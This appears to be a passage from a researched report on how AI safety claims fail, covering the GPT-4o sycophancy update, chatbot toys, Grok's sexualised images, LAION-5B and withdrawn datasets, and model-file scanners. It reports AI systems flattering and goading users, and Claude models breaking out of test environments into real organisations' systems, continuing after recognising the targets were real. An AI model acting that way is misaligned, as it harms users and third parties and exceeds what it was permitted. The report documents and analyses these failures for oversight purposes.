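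Redactions make it harder to judge how candid an assessment is. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful for its November conclusions. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement. METR acknowledged that its report did not make the evidence transparent, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it.

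## Case histories of products and test environments that proved unsafe

Anthropic corrected its risk ratings in scheduled reports. Other safety claims have failed when customers, consumer groups or a search of old logs revealed faults that reviews had missed.

### An update that passed its review

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update was approved for release.

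OpenAI had run standard tests of ability and personality, asked experienced staff to chat with the model, checked its safety and tried it on a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. The other results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

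The user trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people often like being agreed with. That preference had probably also helped to cause the fault, since OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company had no test for sycophancy, even though, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), its published specification for its models has a whole section against it.

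Staff watched user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. The episode lasted five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief fault could reach many people.

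27 April is the better date for the first evidence. A critic could choose an earlier one because testers had doubts before the release, but a feeling that something is off is hard for anyone else to check. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative.

### A teddy bear returns to sale

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on GPT-4o by default. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), notes that FoloToy's website did not claim robust guardrails and gave no age range. The company's safety determination was therefore mostly implicit in its decision to sell a teddy bear. OpenAI barred children under 13 from its own chatbot but let toy companies build on its models,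 provided they kept minors safe.

PIRG's researchers asked Kumma and two other toys about dangerous objects and adult topics, in short conversations and in longer ones of ten minutes to an hour. Kumma told them where to find knives, pills and matches. When running on a model from another company, Mistral, it also explained how to light a match. In the long conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself. The researchers were adults asking questions that a child probably would not ask, and the answers varied from one attempt to the next. The tests showed that Kumma's safeguards could fail, but not how often they would fail with children.

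PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. A day later OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models, according to Briefly's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. On 19 November its chief executive told CNN that the company had withdrawn all its AI products and was conducting an internal safety audit, as reported in Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?*

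Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quotes a Monday statement in which FoloToy cited "a full week of rigorous review", while Bacon dates the announcement to a Friday, so it probably came on 24 or 28 November. FoloToy had again judged its own product. This time an outside test supported the result. PIRG reported on 12 December that the bear no longer talked about matches or sexual kinks, and its 2026 tests also found improvements. But FoloToy knew which faults PIRG had published, and could have fixed those in a week without finding many others.

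OpenAI's suspension applied to one customer. In *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears*, Landymore found other bears on Amazon whose makers said they used OpenAI's technology. One maker promised "100% safe content".

### Amazon takes over the decision

PIRG had also found that another toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, as Harding (2025) reported on 12 December 2025 in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that the bunny failed again in 2026. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed it only after PIRG shared the 2026 results, so it stayed on sale for about 11 months after the first results.

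A brief test would probably have missed the fault. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, R.J. Cross of PIRG said the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes of conversation, and those of another toy, the GoLabs AI Panda, after 30 to 40. The panda also retained past conversations, so switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards, and a young child could pick it up after an older sibling had weakened them.

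NBC News and Common Sense Media also published tests in November 2026. NBC News tested three of Amazon's best-selling AI toys, including the Contixo Pixie Paw, a plush cat that described historical atrocities in graphic detail. Its Amazon listing had advertised "safe roleplay", according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers*. Common Sense Media tested five toys with more than 600 prompts, and all five failed. Amazon removed them from its US store within five days of the first findings, as ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* reports.

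By 2 December Amazon had removed most children's AI toys from its US store, and it now requires brands to get its approval before selling them. Infobae's *Amazon retira juguetes con IA debido a los riesgos de seguridad* (2026) explains that Amazon already required approval for products like fire extinguishers, tyres and life jackets. Brands can meet Amazon's requirements through liability insurance, outside tests or continuing checks. The new rule also covers toys whose AI can be switched off, and toys labelled for ages 14 and up if the maker designs or markets them for younger children.

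Amazon's rule is a form of premarket approval by a retailer. It is stricter than what came before but may not involve much testing. Infobae lists insurance and outside tests as alternatives, so a brand might qualify without a new test. TechRadar's *Amazon acknowledges that AI toys for kids is a dangerous wild west* notes that Amazon has not explained how it will examine the toys. A maker can also avoid the rule by selling elsewhere. FoloToy, for example, sold Kumma through its own website in 2025. New York's response goes further. WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026) reports that the state has banned the sale of AI toys to children for five years, starting 90 days after the governor signed the bill on 24 November.

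Amazon removed improved products as well as faulty ones. Miko was one of the eight brands affected, although PIRG had found that its Miko 3 robot was better than the year before and now let parents turn off the chatbot. The removals did not affect toys already in people's homes. More than 150 organisations and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to notify earlier buyers and offer refunds. The makers could correct many of these toys remotely because the chatbots run on servers, but a retailer cannot.

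### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that people can use by posting requests on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual poses. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. xAI later acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", which implies that it had been relying on safeguards to prevent this.

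On 5 January, the research group AI Forensics reported that about half of the 20,000 Grok images it had collected from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. Grok was posting the images publicly, so xAI could have checked for the problem itself in December.

The company responded in stages. On 4 January X warned that it would act against people who used Grok to make illegal content. By 7 January it had not announced any suspension of the image features, according to Zeale. On 9 January X limited image editing to paying users, who could still undress people in photographs, as Futurism notes. Two days later Malaysia and Indonesia imposed bans. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January the company announced it had blocked Grok's X account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.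 The block also applied to paying users.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. This share includes pictures of people who had no objection, and it does not measure how many abusive images remained. The restriction applied only to Grok on X, and AI Forensics found that people could still generate far more explicit images through Grok's own website and app.

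The block on X came 20 days after AI Forensics' sample began. xAI controlled both the model and the network, so it could have switched off image editing on the first day while it worked on a better filter. OpenAI took about two days to withdraw its update once the fault was clear. The difference probably depends more on what each company was willing to give up than on engineering.

The EU's ban on AI tools that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026, 342 days after the start of the sample. The last 128 of those days were a transition period after the Digital Omnibus became law. The 342 days show how long people might have waited if xAI had done nothing and regulators had lacked other powers. Counting them as a delay in correcting Grok would be misleading, because the ban covers every provider and lawmakers had to write it first.

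### Test networks with an open connection

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it practice targets on a closed network. They often remove the safeguards built into the models ordinary customers use, because these would hide what the model can do. The test's safety therefore depends heavily on the claim that the model cannot reach real systems.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then decided to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) sets out what happened next:

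- On 23 July the company began reviewing its records, saw signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity tests.
- By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April.
- On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests.
- On 30 July it published its findings.

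Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections before the tests or watching the logs during them could have exposed the problem earlier.

The review covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missed runs in August while preparing records for METR, and found a fourth intrusion, from January, among them. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from other kinds of tests, and found the four known cases again but no others as serious.

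The April intrusion went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on the exact date, and the January one for roughly six to eight months. Waiting for complaints would not have helped, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected anything.

In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, and carried on. Anyone who read the logs at the time would have had credible evidence of a fault, so on a strict reading the undetected period was close to zero and most of the delay was recognition lag. This delay matters for Anthropic's other safety claims because its August risk report relied partly on monitoring to catch misbehaviour. thezvi asks how sure the company can be that it would notice misbehaviour, given that it found these intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure.

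Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. By 9 September, 41 days later, it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

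Under the new explanation, stopping the tests was only a partial correction, because it dealt with the open connection in a day but did not change the models. In a simulated repeat of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well these simulations predict real behaviour, but the rates are too high to call the problem solved.

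In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That incident does not belong with these cases because nobody had wrongly certified the test as sealed.

### Fast corrections and slow discoveries

| Case | Start of fault | First credible evidence | Acknowledgement | Formal reclassification | Effect in use |
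|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 |
| Kumma bear | Unknown | 13 November 2025 | 14 November 2025 (OpenAI); by 19 November (FoloToy) | Between 14 and 19 November 2025 | By 12 December 2025, in PIRG's retest |
| Alilo bunny | Unknown | 12 December 2025 | November 2026 (retailers) | November 2026 (retailers) | Unknown for toys already sold |
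| Grok on X | By 25 December 2025 | Late December 2025 | By 7 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 | About 14 January 2026 |
| Anthropic's tests, April intrusion | April 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 24 July 2026; public on 30 July | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's tests, January intrusion | January 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026; public by 9 September | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |

For Anthropic's tests, the table uses the day the company stopped testing as both the date of the reclassification and the date it took effect. That day came before anyone knew about the January intrusion, so the decision lag recorded for that intrusion is negative.

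A company can change something it hosts within a day or two of deciding to, but the decision can take much longer. The Alilo bunny, which also relied on an online chatbot, stayed in shops for 11 months after PIRG published its findings.

How visible a fault is seems to matter more than where the software runs. Ordinary ChatGPT users could notice flattery in a single conversation, and Grok's failures were public. The toys' faults appeared only after long conversations, and the intrusions were visible only in logs that nobody was reading. In the January intrusion, a faster procedure for withdrawing a safety claim would have made almost no difference, because nobody had a reason to start it.

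### How far the cases generalise

These cases became known because someone published them, so they are not a fair sample of AI products. They can prove that a type of failure happens and show how it gets past a review, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. For example, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the update it withdrew is among them, one in five failed, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.5% to 72%.

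The toy tests are a better basis for generalising because the testers also reported which products did well. The failure rate still depends on the standard used. Two of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 tests became sexually explicit, while all five that Common Sense Media tested failed a broader set of checks. The results suggest that serious faults were common among popular AI toys in 2026, but they can't give a percentage for the whole market, because the testers did not choose their toys at random and the coalition counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site.

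Anthropic's review has by far the largest sample. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate covers only one company's tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and it is weak evidence about developers that have not searched their own logs.

The dates are probably biased towards faults that surfaced quickly. The table includes Anthropic's intrusions only because OpenAI published a failure of its own in July. If OpenAI had not done so, the connection might have stayed open for months longer, and all four intrusions could still be unknown.

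## Datasets withdrawn after release and their continued use

Once a public dataset is released, its creators can withdraw only their own copy, and few of the people who copied or adapted it are likely to have told them. OpenAI, by contrast, could withdraw its sycophantic ChatGPT update in about two days because it controlled every copy.

### Written assurances

Dataset makers vouch for their data mainly through documentation, often a datasheet that answers standard questions about how they collected the data, what it contains and what people should not use it for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) warns that makers cannot anticipate every use or misuse, and that a datasheet is not a complete solution to the risks. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) has a field for unsuitable uses, but makers need to list only those they know about. Documentation can also make bad data seem credible, and *The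 Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022) acknowledges that someone might use a future version of the label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known faults.

The makers describe their own data in all these formats, and nobody has to check the answers. *TEDI* (2025) provides questions for comparing such documents, including whether the makers explain how they identified privacy-sensitive content, how they verified it and how uncertain they are. These questions measure disclosure rather than safety, so a dataset could do well if its makers described a poor filter in detail.

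In 2022 the nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. In the datasheet included in *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) warned that putting models into production using the dataset as it stood would be "neither safe nor responsible". But LAION chose a licence, CC BY 4.0, that allows commercial use. The same paper cites Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B, as evidence of the dataset's value, so the warning was already failing to limit use when the paper appeared. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion, had also sponsored the dataset.

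The project also passed two outside checks. The University of Washington told LAION that it did not need an ethics board's approval, because the data was public and the researchers did not intervene with the people in it. These reasons concerned how LAION had collected the images, not what they showed. The ethics reviewers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found no serious issues.

### Why filters leave harmful items behind

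LAION started with about 50 billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to discard about 90% of them. This improved the captions but did little for safety, since a pornographic image with an accurate caption could easily pass. LAION also used CLIP to look for illegal images and remove them. It kept other explicit or offensive images so that researchers could study them. A classifier scored how likely each image was to be "NSFW" (not safe for work), so that users could filter by score. It marked 3% of the images as NSFW.

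Schuhmann and colleagues were inconsistent about how far to trust these tags. In the main text, they advised users not to rely on the tags to create a truly safe subset. In an appendix, they wrote that the tags removed "almost all the unsafe results" and gave confidence that a generative model trained on the data would not produce unexpectedly unsafe images.

They published error rates for an earlier version of the classifier, which they tested on 1,000 hand-checked images from each of five categories. It caught 96.45% of the explicit images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the harmless ones. Suppose that 3% of the 5.85 billion images are explicit, or 175.5 million. A classifier that misses 3.55% of them leaves this many unflagged:

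175.5 million × 0.0355 ≈ 6.2 million

Even a classifier that caught 99.9% of the harmful images would miss about 175,000. The first classifier would also flag about 450 million harmless images, which discourages making it stricter.

These rates cannot describe the tags that LAION released. A classifier that flags 8% of harmless images would flag at least 8% of the collection, but LAION's flagged 3%. The final version may have been more accurate, or it may have missed more, and its users had no published miss rate to check.

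Random checks of the kind China's data standard requires would hardly have helped. LAION eventually removed 2,236 links to suspected child abuse images, about one in every 2.6 million links in the dataset. A reviewer would have had to look at nearly 8 million random images for a 95% chance of seeing one of them.

### An early warning about LAION-400M

LAION had released a smaller dataset, LAION-400M, in the late summer of 2021 and claimed that less than 1% of it was NSFW. Within weeks, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe challenged that claim in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). They typed ordinary words for women, relatives and nationalities into LAION's search page and got pornography, including scenes of sexual violence.

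The search software might have favoured such images, so they also examined the captions and web addresses directly. Of 34,516 entries whose captions contained "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 11,782 (34%) also contained a term from their list of sexual words. LAION's flag marked only 164 of these as NSFW and rated 9,327 as unlikely to be NSFW. But the list included "hot", which a plain text search also finds in "photo", so many of the matches may have been harmless. The search results are better evidence that the dataset contained violent pornography, though they do not show how much.

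In response to criticism, LAION built a new classifier for LAION-5B, but it kept most explicit images and tagged them. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that public chat messages show LAION's leaders had been aware since 2021 that child sexual abuse images could end up in its datasets. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes lead engineer Richard Vencu telling a researcher that LAION had tried to remove links to such images but that there was "no guarantee" it had found them all.

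### The discovery and withdrawal

LAION began distributing LAION-5B on 31 March 2022. Fortune (2023) reports that in September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory received a tip from another researcher, who had noticed suspicious keywords in image descriptions. Thiel used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that this let the researchers search without viewing the material. They reported the matches to child protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

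*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) presented the results of the LAION scan that December. 404 Media reported that the scan found 3,226 suspected images, of which outsiders had validated 1,008. Thiel's team scanned no other dataset, so the results can't be used to compare LAION with the training data that companies keep secret.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2023) described the withdrawal as temporary and pointed to the filters it had applied before release. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it also acknowledged that European law required immediate deletion of the abuse data. It later urged everyone with a copy of the dataset to delete it or remove the suspect links.

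LAION complained that it had heard about the report from journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the maker first. LAION acted within a day of hearing about the report, so an earlier warning would probably have brought the withdrawal forward by weeks, but it would not have affected the copies that other people already had.

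### The cleaned version

LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, 255 days after withdrawing the original. To check its images, LAION obtained more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and others from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It had computed fingerprints of its own images in 2023 to guard against tampering, so its staff could compare the two sets without opening any links. They removed 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008. They also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information, although LAION could confirm only some of them.

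The vast majority of the images that matched abuse material had NSFW scores above 0.99 out of 1. The classifier had therefore labelled them as explicit, though it could not detect that they were illegal. They were in the dataset mainly because LAION's policy was to tag explicit images instead of deleting them, so a better classifier of the same kind would have changed little.

For the new release, LAION deleted about 65 million images that had scores above 0.95 and suspicious-looking text. A stricter version omits 176 million. Anyone with an old copy can delete whatever is missing from the new list. The illegal links are a tiny part of the difference between the two, so comparing them does not reveal which links are illegal.

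LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound and says this refutes claims of many thousands. Many of the links were probably dead, as LAION points out, but the number is an upper bound only for images that child protection organisations already knew about, because an unreported abuse image would have no fingerprint on any list. LAION's narrower claim, that the new dataset contains no links to abuse images known to its partners as of July 2024, is easier to defend and usefully dated.

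LAION still strongly advises against industrial use of Re-LAION-5B while distributing it under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. However, users must state their affiliation and agree to research terms before downloading it from Hugging Face.

### Models trained on the withdrawn data

Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, remained easily available on Hugging Face until Runway ML removed it on 29 August 2024 (The Star, *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, 2024). That was 254 days after LAION withdrew the data. Stanford had identified this lightly filtered version as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Writers for IEEE Spectrum had asked Hugging Face and another site, Civitai, why they hosted it, so outside pressure may have played a part. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models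 that nobody was actively maintaining (ABC News, *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*).

Other copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 remained available after Runway removed its own. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers a file identical to Runway's, which the organisation says it preserves for purposes such as testing old models. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by the user flishh, labels a second copy as a mirror of the deprecated original. In *Legal issue(s)*, written after the cleaned LAION dataset was released, Hugging Face staff member yjernite told a user that an upload appeared to be the original dataset and recommended updating or removing it.

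It is uncertain how much the illegal images changed what the models can do. In a passage of his report quoted by 404 Media, Thiel wrote that their presence does not necessarily influence a model drastically beyond its existing ability to combine sexual content with children. He thought some influence was likely, and was particularly concerned about repeated images of the same victims. Retraining on Re-LAION-5B would therefore end the use of known abuse images but might leave much of the dangerous ability in place. Thiel called for hosts to withdraw the "tainted models" that can still produce such images, a step that does not require knowing how they acquired the ability.

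Stable Diffusion drew on the English part of LAION-5B, where LAION later found 788 matches with Thiel's fingerprints, so the concern that it was trained on abuse material is well founded. IEEE Spectrum's writers go too far, though, when they state that every model trained on LAION-5B was trained on such material, because developers often used filtered parts of the dataset and some links no longer worked.

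### Use of two face datasets after withdrawal

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) measures what happens after a dataset is withdrawn. From a list of 54 datasets for recognising faces and people, it covers the two most cited of those withdrawn by their makers. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million photographs of "celebrities", many of them fairly ordinary people who had not consented. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus. Both disappeared from their official sites in April 2019, after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. The paper also covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 dataset that remained available.

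In December 2020, Peng and colleagues collected papers that cited the datasets or well-known derivatives, such as cropped versions and models trained on the images. They sampled 20% of the papers for each dataset, up to 400, and Peng read them to see which data the researchers had actually used. The final sample had 946 papers.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
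| Uses in papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Through the original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Through derived datasets | 17 | 72 |
| Through trained models | 26 | 0 |
| Original still available | Yes, from third parties | Not found |

Since the sample covered a fifth of the papers, the full collection probably contained about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in 2020. Most researchers using the Duke data did not need the original, because 63 of the 73 uses in the sample were of DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version that had stayed online.

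Some of these researchers may have started before April 2019 or already had papers under review, so not every use was necessarily a decision to ignore the withdrawal. Other researchers may have switched to different data because of it, which Peng and colleagues could not measure without a comparison group. They treat their counts as lower bounds because they missed some derivatives, did not count use outside published research, and could not tell exactly which dataset the researchers had used in 42 papers. Their data end in 2020, so they do not show when use stopped, if it has.

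MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research. Of 21 online repositories with models trained on it, three kept that restriction, nine had licences that permit commercial use and nine had no licence. Peng and colleagues found anecdotal evidence in online discussions that developers routinely assume a dataset's licence does not bind models trained on it. They did not establish whether this assumption is legally correct.

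### How to withdraw a dataset

A user who finds a dataset's web page missing cannot tell from this that the data is harmful. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules, but the dataset's website simply went offline. Runway's explanation for removing Stable Diffusion 1.5 was equally uninformative.

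*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared six datasets that had been fully or partly withdrawn. The makers of three gave some public notice on their websites. Only the makers of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels, asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Even then, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets derived from Tiny Images, remained in use without a systematic review. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, but less than two months later someone uploaded it to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents. The six cases were prominent scandals and may not be typical, since users might hear even less about quieter withdrawals.

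Luccioni and colleagues propose that dataset makers publish a deprecation report with the reasons for withdrawal, the risks, a timeline and a way to appeal. Each dataset would have a permanent identifier, and a central repository would record its status. Conferences and journals would check submissions for withdrawn data. These checks seem the most useful part of the proposal because they would reach researchers who downloaded the data years ago and never visit its website, though they would not reach companies that don't publish.

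Some datasets no longer have a maker who can write a report. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), which concerns datasets for testing AI, proposes letting government agencies, industry bodies or public-interest groups deprecate such datasets and publish lists of them. It calls for extra transparency in these cases because outsiders have their own motives. For example, an industry body might want to retire a test on which its members do badly.

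### Which delay is longest

| Case | Start of fault | First credible evidence | Acknowledgement | Formal reclassification | Effect in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | 31 March 2022 | 19 December 2023 | 19 December 2023 | 19 December 2023 | Incomplete; a copy surfaced after 30 August 2024 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | December 2023 | None by Runway | 29 August 2024 | Incomplete; identical copies remain online |
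| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016 | By April 2019 | None by Microsoft | April 2019 | Incomplete in 2020 |
| DukeMTMC | 2016 | By April 2019 | June 2019 | April 2019 | Incomplete in 2020 |

The child abuse images in LAION-5B went undetected for 628 days, and the recognition and decision lags that followed were zero. Counting from the private tip in September 2023 would shorten the undetected period and add about three months of recognition lag, but LAION did not have that information. A critic could count from 2021, when an audit by Birhane and colleagues showed that LAION's filters were unreliable, though it did not show that the later dataset contained child abuse images.

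In all four cases the uptake lag has no known end, because nobody knows how many copies exist and so nobody can measure when nine in ten have gone. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the lag has lasted more than two years since Runway removed the model, longer than the time from the model's release to Stanford's report. Uptake is therefore the longest delay once a dataset or model has spread.

Problems in a dataset can go undetected for years. ImageNet, an influential image collection released in 2009, had offensive labels for people that its makers began removing only in 2019. Peng and colleagues think the labels would have offended people in 2009 too, and suggest that researchers later had more to gain from publishing such criticism. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found child abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset available since 2019 for training software to detect nudity. A developer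 who used it to build a safety filter would have handled illegal images.

### Withdrawal, audit and replication

Withdrawing a dataset can make research harder to check. Peng and colleagues cite Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who argue that researchers need to be able to study datasets that helped to build systems in everyday use. LAION says that open data lets anyone look for faults. Thiel, for example, could search LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. A policy that embarrasses open projects but doesn't cover secret datasets could lead developers to publish less.

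The replication argument is weaker for LAION-5B because the dataset consists of links, and LAION never guaranteed that the images would stay online. Two teams that downloaded it a year apart would have obtained different images even without the withdrawal. The research version of Re-LAION-5B drops about 1% of the original links. Most findings would probably hold with the smaller dataset, but nobody could use it to reproduce an older model exactly.

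Auditors can also work without a public download. Makers can keep the documentation, licence and reasons for withdrawal online while giving the data only to researchers whose requests they have approved. Peng and colleagues cite the Fragile Families Challenge, a research competition that used sensitive data, as an example of case-by-case access. Illegal images need even tighter control, but auditors can use digital fingerprints to check for them without opening any. Microsoft did nearly the opposite when it withdrew MS-Celeb-1M. It removed the licence from public view, so researchers could no longer easily look up the terms, while the photographs remained available from Academic Torrents.

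## Software components, safety scans and purchased certificates

Developers build AI products largely from components that other people publish. These include model files, code libraries, connectors that link an AI system to services such as email, and add-ons that give an AI agent instructions for new tasks. A developer who cannot inspect every component may rely on a "safe" label from the site that hosts a component, or on a certificate its supplier bought.

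### What a "safe" label on a model means

A model file saved in pickle, a Python format, contains instructions that rebuild the model when someone opens the file. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or take over the computer. Newer formats such as Safetensors hold only data, but pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them, including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

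According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file each time someone uploads a change. It uses a general malware scanner, a tool that looks for suspicious instructions in pickle files, and commercial model scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) explains that the site's final label is the most severe of the scanners' results. A file without a label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

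"Safe" therefore means only that no scanner recognised malicious code, not that the model gives accurate answers or refuses dangerous requests. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could pass every scan, even though its training data came from LAION-5B.

The label doesn't even guarantee that a scanner could read the file. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded harmful test files in a format that none of the scanners supported, and the site labelled them "Safe" although they had not been checked.

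The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 of them said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with scanners. Respondents rated their comfort with opening a model in the software library Keras at an average of 4.5 out of 10 with its "safe mode" off and 7.8 with it on. But Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection. The sample was small and came partly from social media, but the same people answered both questions, so the difference is probably not due to who took part.

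### False alarms and missed malware

Two studies from 2026 measured how well free scanners detect malicious models. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 newly uploaded models from three sites in isolation and watched what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, and then checked how many of the 41 the scanners detected.

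| Scanner | Harmless test files flagged | Malicious test files missed | Malicious Hugging Face models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 71% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 44% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 20% |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed no malicious files in the test but missed nearly half of the malicious models on the site. Test collections probably overstate how well scanners work, because they contain many attacks that researchers have already described. The test rates also exclude files that a scanner could not process, which for ModelScan were a fifth of the total.

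The Hugging Face figures have a different weakness, because they cover only the 41 models that Ali and Case's own tool caught. The tool missed 37 of the 84 files labelled malicious in a public collection. At least 23 of those 37 ran harmlessly, for example by just printing a message, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as malicious.

Results can also depend on how a team runs a scanner. Ali and Case reported that Fickling missed 82 of those 84 files. Qin and colleagues used nearly all of the same files in their test of Fickling and reported a miss rate of about 1%.

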